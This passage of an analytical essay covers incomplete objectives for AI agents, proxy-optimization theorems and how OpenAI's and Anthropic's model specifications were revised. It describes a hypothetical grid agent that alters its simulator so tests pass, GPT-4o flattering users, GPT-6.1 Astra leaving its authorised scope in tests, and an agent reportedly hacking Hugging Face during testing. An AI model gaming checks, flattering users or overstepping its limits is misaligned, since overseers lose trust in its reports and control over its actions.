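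Language models have since made part of this proposal look much more practical. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and a current model would almost certainly infer that the owner wants the vase intact. Because models can fill such gaps, which software in Humphrey's day did not, agents can work from much shorter statements of what people want. But Yang and colleagues' experiments showed that models fill some gaps much less reliably than others, and that an update can undo the good behaviour.

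An agent can also know a norm without acting on it. The worker avoids the vase partly because breaking it could lead to a fine or a lost job, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such penalties are difficult to transfer to machines. They suggest something closer to guilt, in which the agent counts it as a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrongful.

They also draw a lesson from economists who study jobs with several parts. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may work better. Similarly, AI designers who can state only part of what they want may do better to weaken the reward for that part.

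### What optimization does to an omission

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, such as a website's advertising revenue, the quality and variety of its content, and the well-being of its community. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase forever. The person gives a robot a stated objective, the proxy, that includes only $J$ of these attributes, where $J < L$. The robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy, which either reaches its maximum or, if it has none, rises without limit.

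Their first theorem is that if the world settles down under this process, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. This is because if an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one. This would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have finished.

For example, suppose an agent allocates up to ten hours of a clinic's staff time between answering the phone ($a$ hours) and checking prescriptions ($b$ hours), so $a + b \le 10$. The value to the clinic is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so each extra hour on either job helps less than the one before. The clinic starts with $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, which leaves two hours unused. The manager's objective covers only the phone, so the agent maximizes $\sqrt{a}$.

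| Stage | $a$ | $b$ | Proxy $\sqrt{a}$ | Value $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 1.73 | 3.97 |
| Agent has used the spare hours | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Agent has moved three hours from checking | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Agent has moved four hours | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises at every stage, while the value rises to its maximum possible level, 4.47, and then falls. It drops below its starting level when $a$ passes about 9.1. A manager who watched only the phone would see steady improvement.

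An incomplete objective does not always leave people worse off. If the clinic had started with one hour on each job, the value would have been 2, and the same optimization would have raised it to 3.16. The loss in the example is limited because $b$ can't fall below zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for every value $u$, the set of achievable states with a value of at least $u$ must be compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or has a value below $u$. Second, an unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the value below $u$, however low $u$ is.

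Suppose $a + b \le 10$ still holds, but $b$ is a financial reserve that can turn into debt, and the value is $-e^{-a} - e^{-b}$. At $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the value is about −0.06. If $b$ can't fall below 0, an agent that maximizes $a$ alone ends with a value of about −1. If $b$ can fall to −5, the agent reaches $a = 15$ and a value of about −148. If $b$ can fall to −10, the value is about −22,000.

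The theorem shows what may happen once an objective is incomplete for any reason, including simple forgetfulness. It does not show that people are unable to know their requirements, since the person in the model has complete and exact preferences but can pass only some of them to the robot. An important difference from ordinary software is that an agent may act to exploit what was left out. A booking program with no limit on bookings per patient doesn't encourage patients to reserve three slots, but an agent that maximizes the number of bookings might.

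Real agents may not optimize as hard as the robot in the model. An agent that looks for a cheap flight normally stops when it has found one, and may never come near the point where saving more money means sacrificing something important to the traveller. The model is therefore a better description of agents that keep improving a score than of agents that finish a task and stop.

### Updating the proxy midway

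Updating the objective can prevent the loss. Suppose the manager notices, when $a = 8$ and $b = 2$, that the staff are neglecting prescriptions. She changes the objective from $\sqrt{a}$ to $\sqrt{b}$, so the agent moves hours back to checking. By the time both jobs have five hours, the value has risen from 4.24 to 4.47. But if she stops paying attention, the agent continues to $a = 0$ and $b = 10$, where nobody answers the phone and the value is 3.16 again.

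Neither of her objectives was complete, so she has to keep checking. If she checks each time the agent moves an hour, and always chooses the job where another hour would help most, then once the division reaches 5–5 it will stay between 4–6 and 6–4. From then on, the value never falls below $\sqrt{6} + \sqrt{4} \approx 4.45$, which is very close to the best possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general result of this kind, but only under demanding conditions. The person must be able to tell which attributes matter most at the moment, including those missing from the current objective. The robot must change the world slowly compared with the time between checks, and it must not prevent people from changing its objective. It must also be efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmentioned attribute only to increase a mentioned one. Without this last condition, a robot could destroy a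 great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain in its current objective, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off immediately.

Designers could also make the agent leave unmentioned attributes as they are. In the clinic, it would keep $b$ at 5 and use only the two spare hours, which happens to give the best result. If it started with one hour on each job, it would reach $a = 9$ and $b = 1$, with a value of 4, which is better than 3.16 but well short of 4.47. In practice, designers would have to tell the agent to preserve things that nobody has thought of, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult.

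The result on updating supports Humphrey's advice to build and test in small steps, but the steps help only if people can act on what they learn. Suppose the manager asks an agent to delete duplicate patient records, and it permanently deletes one of every pair with the same surname, address and date of birth. The next day she learns that some of the pairs were twins. She has discovered a requirement she missed, but revising the objective won't recover the records.

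Developers of ordinary software also face this risk and reduce it with backups and test copies. The manager could let the agent work on a copy of the records first, or require her approval for each batch of deletions. She would then discover the missing requirement in something like a prototype. This is harder if the agent's task involves people outside the clinic, because a copy of the database doesn't include patients who have already received an email.

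### Tasks that no reward can express

An objective can be incomplete partly because of the form in which designers write it. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward function is usually *Markov*, meaning that the reward at each step depends on the current situation and action, and perhaps the next situation, but not on earlier history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some tasks cannot be expressed with such a reward function.

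One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may go left, right, up or down but must always move in the same direction. Another has the same structure as the following task. A robot paints two rooms, one after the other, and can make each red or blue. The owner wants the rooms to have different colours and doesn't care which is which. Let $r_1$ and $b_1$ be the rewards for painting the first room red or blue, and let $r_2$ and $b_2$ be the rewards for the second. Whatever these numbers are,

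$$(r_1 + b_2) + (b_1 + r_2) = (r_1 + r_2) + (b_1 + b_2)$$

The left side adds the totals for the two acceptable results, and the right side adds the totals for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable results get the highest possible total, $v$, then both sides equal $2v$. Neither total on the right can exceed $v$, so each must equal $v$, and the robot would rate two red rooms as highly as either acceptable result.

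The owner knows exactly what she wants and can say it in one sentence, so the limit comes from the language used to express the objective rather than from her knowledge of her needs. It disappears if the description of the situation in the second room includes the colour of the first, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for a different colour and 0 for the same one. Abel and colleagues also separate knowing a task from expressing it. In their account, a designer, Alice, first has a task in mind and then looks for a reward that conveys it to a learning agent, Bob. For finite environments, they also give efficient algorithms that either find a suitable Markov reward or report that none exists.

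These failures also appeared when Abel and colleagues generated random tasks for small environments, typically with four states and three possible actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the tasks but not all. Researchers have since studied more closely which tasks Markov rewards can express, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) cites three papers that give necessary and sufficient conditions for particular types of task.

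Another of their theorems, which matters more for general-purpose agents, shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. Alice may therefore have to know which environment Bob will work in before she can write his reward, and developers of general-purpose agents usually don't know where their agents will work. Alice could again know her needs completely and still lack either knowledge of the environment or a language that can state the task independently of it.

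### Recent arguments against fixed objectives

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. They consider an agent capable enough to find the best way of achieving a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In one example, an agent maintains the software for a power grid and is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most cuts happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes improve its score but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

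An incompetent agent could not do this, because it would struggle to get any change to the code accepted. In the model, random behaviour is useless but fairly safe, and the danger comes from competence. The main theorem has the form

$$I \ge \frac{d}{p}$$

Here $I$ is the number of bits of information the stated objective contains about people's preferences, and $d$ measures how much better a safe result has to be than the result of optimizing an arbitrary objective. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The highest of these probabilities is $p$. If $p$ is small, the objective has to identify many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unachievable.

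For example, suppose that, on a scale where 1 is the best result, safety requires an average of 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields an average of 0.001. Then $d$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte. This is far too much for a person to write but not obviously too much for a system to learn from data. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

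The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Real preferences don't fit this assumption. Someone who knows that people object to a blackout in Lyon can infer that they would object to one in Marseille. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value. They argue that the required information would still be enormous, but they also assume that all outcomes in a group are equally achievable. That assumption is doubtful for a broad group such as "the lights stay on", which an agent can often achieve even when it can't bring about one particular sequence of events.

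An objective with enough information could exist, but writing one may be impractical because there may be too many possible failures to exclude beforehand. Designers can usually correct a particular failure once they have identified it. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an objective with very little information can be useful if designers limit the agent's capabilities by the right amount, much as the clinic gained from an agent that stopped early.

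Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues more broadly that no fixed statement of human values is enough for an increasingly capable and independent agent. He gives three reasons. Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality cannot be weighed on a common scale. And agents change the world in ways that change the meaning of the concepts in their objectives. He claims these problems are worse in combination, because the known remedies for each rely on something that another of the problems rules out.

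The gap between facts and values matters less for ordinary requirements than he suggests. The clinic manager wants shorter waits, and an agent can help her without knowing what she ought to want. The gap matters more when an agent has to decide whose interests should prevail.

Spizzirri's argument about competing values assumes that an agent needs a complete ranking of the possible results. But a specification can allow several results, as the one for the joint bank account did when it let either holder have the money. Spizzirri replies that the agent still has to choose one option when it acts, and that if it chooses arbitrarily, it can no longer be said to follow people's values. That seems too strong, because if people consider two options acceptable and have no basis for ranking them, an arbitrary choice between them still respects what they want.

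The argument about changing concepts is better, and it resembles McCracken and Jackson's claim that a system changes what its users need. Developers might train an assistant to get users' consent, defined as explicit approval, before important actions. After months of friendly conversation, users may approve things they would otherwise have refused. People would then need to distinguish explicit approval from free approval, and an objective written earlier may not make that distinction. But like McCracken and Jackson's claim, the example doesn't show that nobody could have foreseen the problem. Spizzirri describes it before it has become common, so a designer could account for it now.

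Spizzirri traces the trap to *closure*, the point at which a specification stops changing in response to the activity it governs. He accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor, and he doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail. He rejects regular updates as a full solution because the agent still has a fixed target between them. He is right that updates don't change what kind of thing the objective is, but that doesn't make them inadequate. The clinic example shows that a series of fixed, incomplete targets can work well if the updates come often enough. His alternative is an agent whose values develop continuously through interaction with people. He admits that such an agent could be manipulated or go wrong in unpredictable ways, and that critics may fairly call the idea a placeholder until somebody builds one.

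Spizzirri also cites Szasz, who argues from the theory of computation that no program can always decide whether an agent's behaviour on an open-ended task serves the intended goal. Even if this is correct, it limits how well we can check behaviour against a goal, not how well we can state the goal. The same is true of Turing's result about programs that never stop.

### Objectives stated by reference

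The best reply to the transfer argument is that an objective can identify what people want without listing it. A will that leaves a house "to my eldest grandchild" can be complete before any grandchildren exist. The manager could likewise tell her agent to "shorten the wait in whatever way I would endorse if I knew the results". She doesn't yet know that she would object to the recorded menu, but the instruction excludes it. On this view, an objective can be complete even if people don't know all their requirements, and the transfer argument fails because its second premise applies only to requirements that people spell out.

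Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that an agent refer to a community's norms instead of storing a copy of them. Some researchers have designed agents that treat the user's preferences as unknown and estimate them from what the user says and does.

The obvious objection is that the instruction may be complete and the agent may still not know how to carry it out. An executor can identify the eldest grandchild from birth certificates, but the agent has no such record of what the manager would endorse. It has to predict her reaction to the recorded menu. If nobody could have told in advance that older patients would hang up, the agent is in the same position as Humphrey's designers.

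A reference to "whatever I would endorse" is also ambiguous, because the manager might endorse the menu today, reject it after a week of complaints and accept it again after the agent has explained the savings. It also gives the agent a reason to persuade her. She could specify that she must know all the relevant facts and be free from manipulation, but she would then have to say which facts are relevant and what counts as manipulation. Spizzirri makes a similar point against giving agents a procedure for working out values instead of the values themselves. Somebody has to choose the procedure, and philosophers disagree about both the right procedure and its results. He adds that agents designed to estimate a user's preferences assume that the user has a scale of value and are uncertain about which one it is.

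An objective defined as "what the user would endorse" may sometimes refer to nothing definite. The receptionist in the earlier example had no opinion about text-message reminders until she saw one offered. Perhaps it was already true that she would like them, and the agent could have predicted it. But if her opinion depended on which replies she happened to see first, "what she would endorse" had no definite meaning beforehand. Such an objective works for needs that people have but can't yet express, and less well for needs that the agent's own actions will create.

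As the rejoinder shows, stating objectives by reference doesn't remove the need to learn from use, but it has an advantage over listing them. An agent with a list has no reason to ask about anything that isn't on it, whereas an agent that is trying to do what the manager would endorse, and knows it may be wrong, has reason to ask her about the menu or to try it on Tuesday mornings before using it all week. When patients complain, it can change its estimate of what she wants without anyone rewriting the objective. But if it treats its first estimate as final and optimizes that, the estimate becomes a proxy objective, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to whatever the estimate leaves out.

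## How written objectives for deployed AI models have been revised

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Both companies have rewritten these standing objectives and explained some of the changes, so there is a public record of how the stated objectives changed once people were using the models.

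A revision alone doesn't show that use revealed a new need. A developer may have had to correct a model or its rules because nobody had stated the requirement, because the developer had stated it but not tested for it, because testing had shown that the model didn't comply, or because an outside event had made a new requirement necessary. Only a previously unstated requirement that came to light through use directly supports Humphrey's principle.

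### The Model Spec from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). It gave reasons for the main revisions in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) and in its *Model Release Notes*. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies those notes, lists no further revision between 29 October and 17 November 2026.

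| Version | Main changes | OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | More emphasis on customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom | Outside feedback, research, and experience that included serving users |
| September 2025 | Rules for agents; a new top level of authority | The release of ChatGPT Agent, related research and public input |
| October 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance | To support people's well-being |
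| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | To set out more clearly how it builds products for teenagers |
| August 2026 | A section on the model's capabilities and limits; old guidance removed | To add clarity; the old guidance was for earlier kinds of model |
| October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; more on human oversight and memory; most style guidance removed | To clarify how the model should use judgment in unfamiliar situations |

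Of these explanations, only the one from February 2025 mentions experience of serving users, and OpenAI didn't connect that experience to any particular change. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI lists four usual sources of revisions: public feedback, problems its staff notice during development and testing, changes in its own policies, and new capabilities or products. Public feedback can contain discoveries made through use, but staff can find problems before release, and OpenAI can change a policy without having discovered anything.

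OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which "cannot anticipate all possible cases" and so needs later rulings to interpret it. For cases without a specific rule, OpenAI provides defaults, lists of considerations to weigh (such as preferring reversible actions), and worked examples near difficult boundaries. But it does aim for a complete list of *high-level* policies against which people can evaluate a model.

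That list has also grown, which may mean it had gaps. OpenAI added a section on users' ties to other people in October 2025 and the one on capabilities and limits in August 2026. But a new heading can cover material that was already there. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI said that the five values of October 2026 were already in the document.

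OpenAI also argued against just telling a capable model to "be helpful and safe", because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs people want and such a short rule would leave the public nothing specific to debate. This is an objection to relying entirely on objectives stated by reference.

The October 2026 version nevertheless moves partly in that direction. OpenAI now wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's argument that literal obedience fails where judgment matters most, "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". But the model is not supposed to treat its prediction of what a user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

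In one of the new examples, a user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby for under $20. An old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy that the user has never told the model about. In the approved answer, the model finds a restaurant, brings up the allergy and asks whether to add a note to the order. OpenAI counts it as a mistake to place the order without mentioning the allergy or to add the note without asking.

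The request omits something the user knows, so asking a question reveals it before anyone eats. The blogger found the example odd because pad thai normally comes with peanuts, and complained that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and a rewritten one in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one reason for the change was that Claude had trouble applying the earlier guidelines to new situations and might respond badly to a prompt that no instruction covered. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the new approach as a move away from training the model on a simple list of rules.

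This is mostly evidence about the form of the instructions rather than support for Humphrey. Suppose a model's list of rules includes referring anyone who asks about medicines to a doctor, and then a doctor asks about a dose. Anthropic could have known that it wanted the doctor to get an answer and still have written a rule that produced a refusal. Explaining the rule's purpose might prevent this mistake without anyone learning anything new about what doctors need.

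Anthropic is at least as open as OpenAI about the limits of its text. It calls the constitution a "living document", as *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* reports, and it sought comments from outside experts. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic predicts that parts of the document will look mistaken in retrospect. The document covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, because some specialised models don't fully fit it.

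Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude, while OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its main audience was human. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes OpenAI's October revision as echoing Anthropic's approach. The blogger disagrees, thinking that OpenAI still relies on rules of action, perhaps more than before, where Anthropic emphasises character. Both companies expect situations they haven't written about.

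### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failure of this period involved a requirement it had already written down. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling users what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognised the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

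OpenAI's written rules had already covered sycophancy for more than two months. When the company revised the Model Spec in February, The Decoder reported that future models were meant to act as a "firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawal, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, links to a section on avoiding sycophancy in the 11 April version, dated two weeks before the update.

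The rules discouraged sycophancy but did not forbid it. OpenAI treats avoiding sycophancy as a default that applies unless someone asks for something different. Most people who asked ChatGPT for advice that weekend had presumably not asked for flattery, so the default applied.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the evaluations used to approve the release measured sycophancy, even though people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released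 the update.

OpenAI believes the fault arose from several changes that had each looked beneficial. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers that score well on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone describes a bad business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Two new signals each score the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

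| Weight on the new signals | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% (one new signal) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% (both new signals) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training still favours honesty when either new signal is added alone, but favours flattery when both are added. A team that tested the two changes separately would have seen nothing wrong with the ranking.

The thumbs ratings are a proxy objective here, because they don't measure whether the advice helps the person later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users had in effect tried the product before its release, as Humphrey recommended, but their ratings were misleading. Trying a system reveals a problem only if someone measures the right thing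 or listens to complaints.

General use then showed within days that the model was breaking a known rule. This is much stronger evidence for Ziv's concern about how far developers can trust a system that has passed its tests than for Humphrey's claim about needs. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release. In March 2026 it also published a set of tests intended to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible.

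On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-6 that non-paying ChatGPT users get, partly to reduce overly flattering language, according to Releasebot. The company had stated a requirement against such language before it released the GPT-4o update eighteen months earlier, and it was still trying to satisfy it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the rule about scope

Testing caught the problem earlier with another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

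OpenAI had written the relevant rule a year earlier, in the September 2025 revision, which told agents to act within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI compared this to a consultant working under a "Scope of Work", which covers the permitted actions, the intermediate goals and the costs. OpenAI therefore knew the requirement without needing the public to use the model first, and it tested the model and found that it fell short.

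Some of the individual failures may have been less clear-cut. If a user asks an agent to fix a program and the agent reads a file in a neighbouring folder, the two may never have agreed whether that was allowed. The general rule would be known, but how it applied to the task would be unsettled. But a company would be unlikely to withhold a major model over a few such ambiguous cases.

Even a developer that tests for every stated requirement will miss some failures because they are rare. OpenAI writes that real use contains a long tail of situations that "only show up at scale". Suppose one conversation in ten million leads a model to break a particular rule. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 0.1% chance of including such a case. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users (OpenAI's 2025 figure) has one conversation a week, about 50 cases will occur weekly. The only practical way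 to find the failure is then through real use, even though the developers already knew the rule.

### Looking for a requirement nobody had stated

The table sorts the cases by the four explanations.

| Explanation | Example | Support for Humphrey's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had stated the requirement | Taking particular care when people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice | Direct, if use revealed the need |
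| The developer had stated it but not tested for it | Sycophancy in the GPT-4o update | None |
| The developer had stated and tested it, but the model didn't comply | GPT-6.1 Astra and its authorised scope | None |
| An outside event made it necessary | Rules for agents, once ChatGPT could take actions | None |

The entry on agents needs a slight qualification, because the event outside the Model Spec was OpenAI's own release of the agent. Researchers had described the need beforehand, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did in 2018 with their example of the robot and the vase.

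Personal advice is the best candidate for a need discovered through use. OpenAI said one of the biggest lessons of the GPT-4o episode was that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company hadn't seen as much of this even a year earlier and hadn't made it a primary focus. It concluded that it had to treat this use with great care. Under Harker's classification, this would be a consequential requirement because it came from use.

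Even so, OpenAI could have seen some of it coming. It had researchers studying emotional reliance before the update, although its pre-release checks did not yet include their work. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed to find people confiding in ELIZA, a far simpler chatbot he had written. A team that had looked into this history could have proposed a rule about emotional reliance well before OpenAI added one in October 2025. The case therefore supports the empirical reading of Humphrey's principle, not the in-principle one.

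Another candidate is a new rule in the October 2026 version, which requires OpenAI's models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless told otherwise, even if a task looks like a simulation or a test. The news outlet CNA connects the revision to growing scrutiny after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The connection is CNA's own, but it would explain the rule.

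If the connection is right, OpenAI probably learned little about its needs from the incident, since it surely never wanted its agents to break into other companies. The failure was in an assumption of the kind Lehman described, that an agent under test could affect only the test. The new rule may also have a gap because, as thezvi points out, it mentions only side effects, when an action's direct effects can be just as real.

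A survey, as well as use, revealed disagreements with the rules. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, much as an analyst interviews customers. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company adopted some changes where they didn't. Many of the respondents may have used chatbots before, though, so the survey doesn't show that people without that experience could have suggested the same changes.

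### Why the published record is weak evidence

Developers decide what to publish and when. Late in 2025 Richard Weiss, a user of Claude Opus 4.5, got the model to reproduce a long document describing its values. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Anthropic did not publish the full constitution until January 2026. Anyone who dated Anthropic's change of approach from its publications would have dated it too late, and might have attributed the change to a later event. Independent accounts have a similar problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy compares OpenAI's statements with its actions, but must rely on publicly reported information.

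Some revisions also reflect a change in what the developer chooses to require. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the authority of its rule on controlling side effects, so users can now explicitly override it. It also removed its instructions to "love humanity" and "be curious" and most of its style guidance. OpenAI explained that the form of an answer should depend on each user's preferences, but the blogger objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Experience with users may have persuaded OpenAI that the old guidance was too uniform, but it could equally have reached that view through reasoning alone.

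Sometimes a developer has to choose between people's wishes even when those wishes are clear. Suppose a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model checks first, and orders the cake if the user explicitly overrides the earlier instruction. The blogger would let people bind themselves more firmly. By watching more users order cake, the developer might learn how often they regret it, but would still have to decide whether the earlier or the later wish should count.

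There is also no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of the later changes further analysis would have prevented. A list of revisions makes it easy to overlook the rules that did not change. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI left its "red line" principles unchanged and kept the basic order of authority among its own rules, developers' instructions and users' requests. The company may have got these requirements right before most of this use took place, or nobody may yet have had a good reason to question them.
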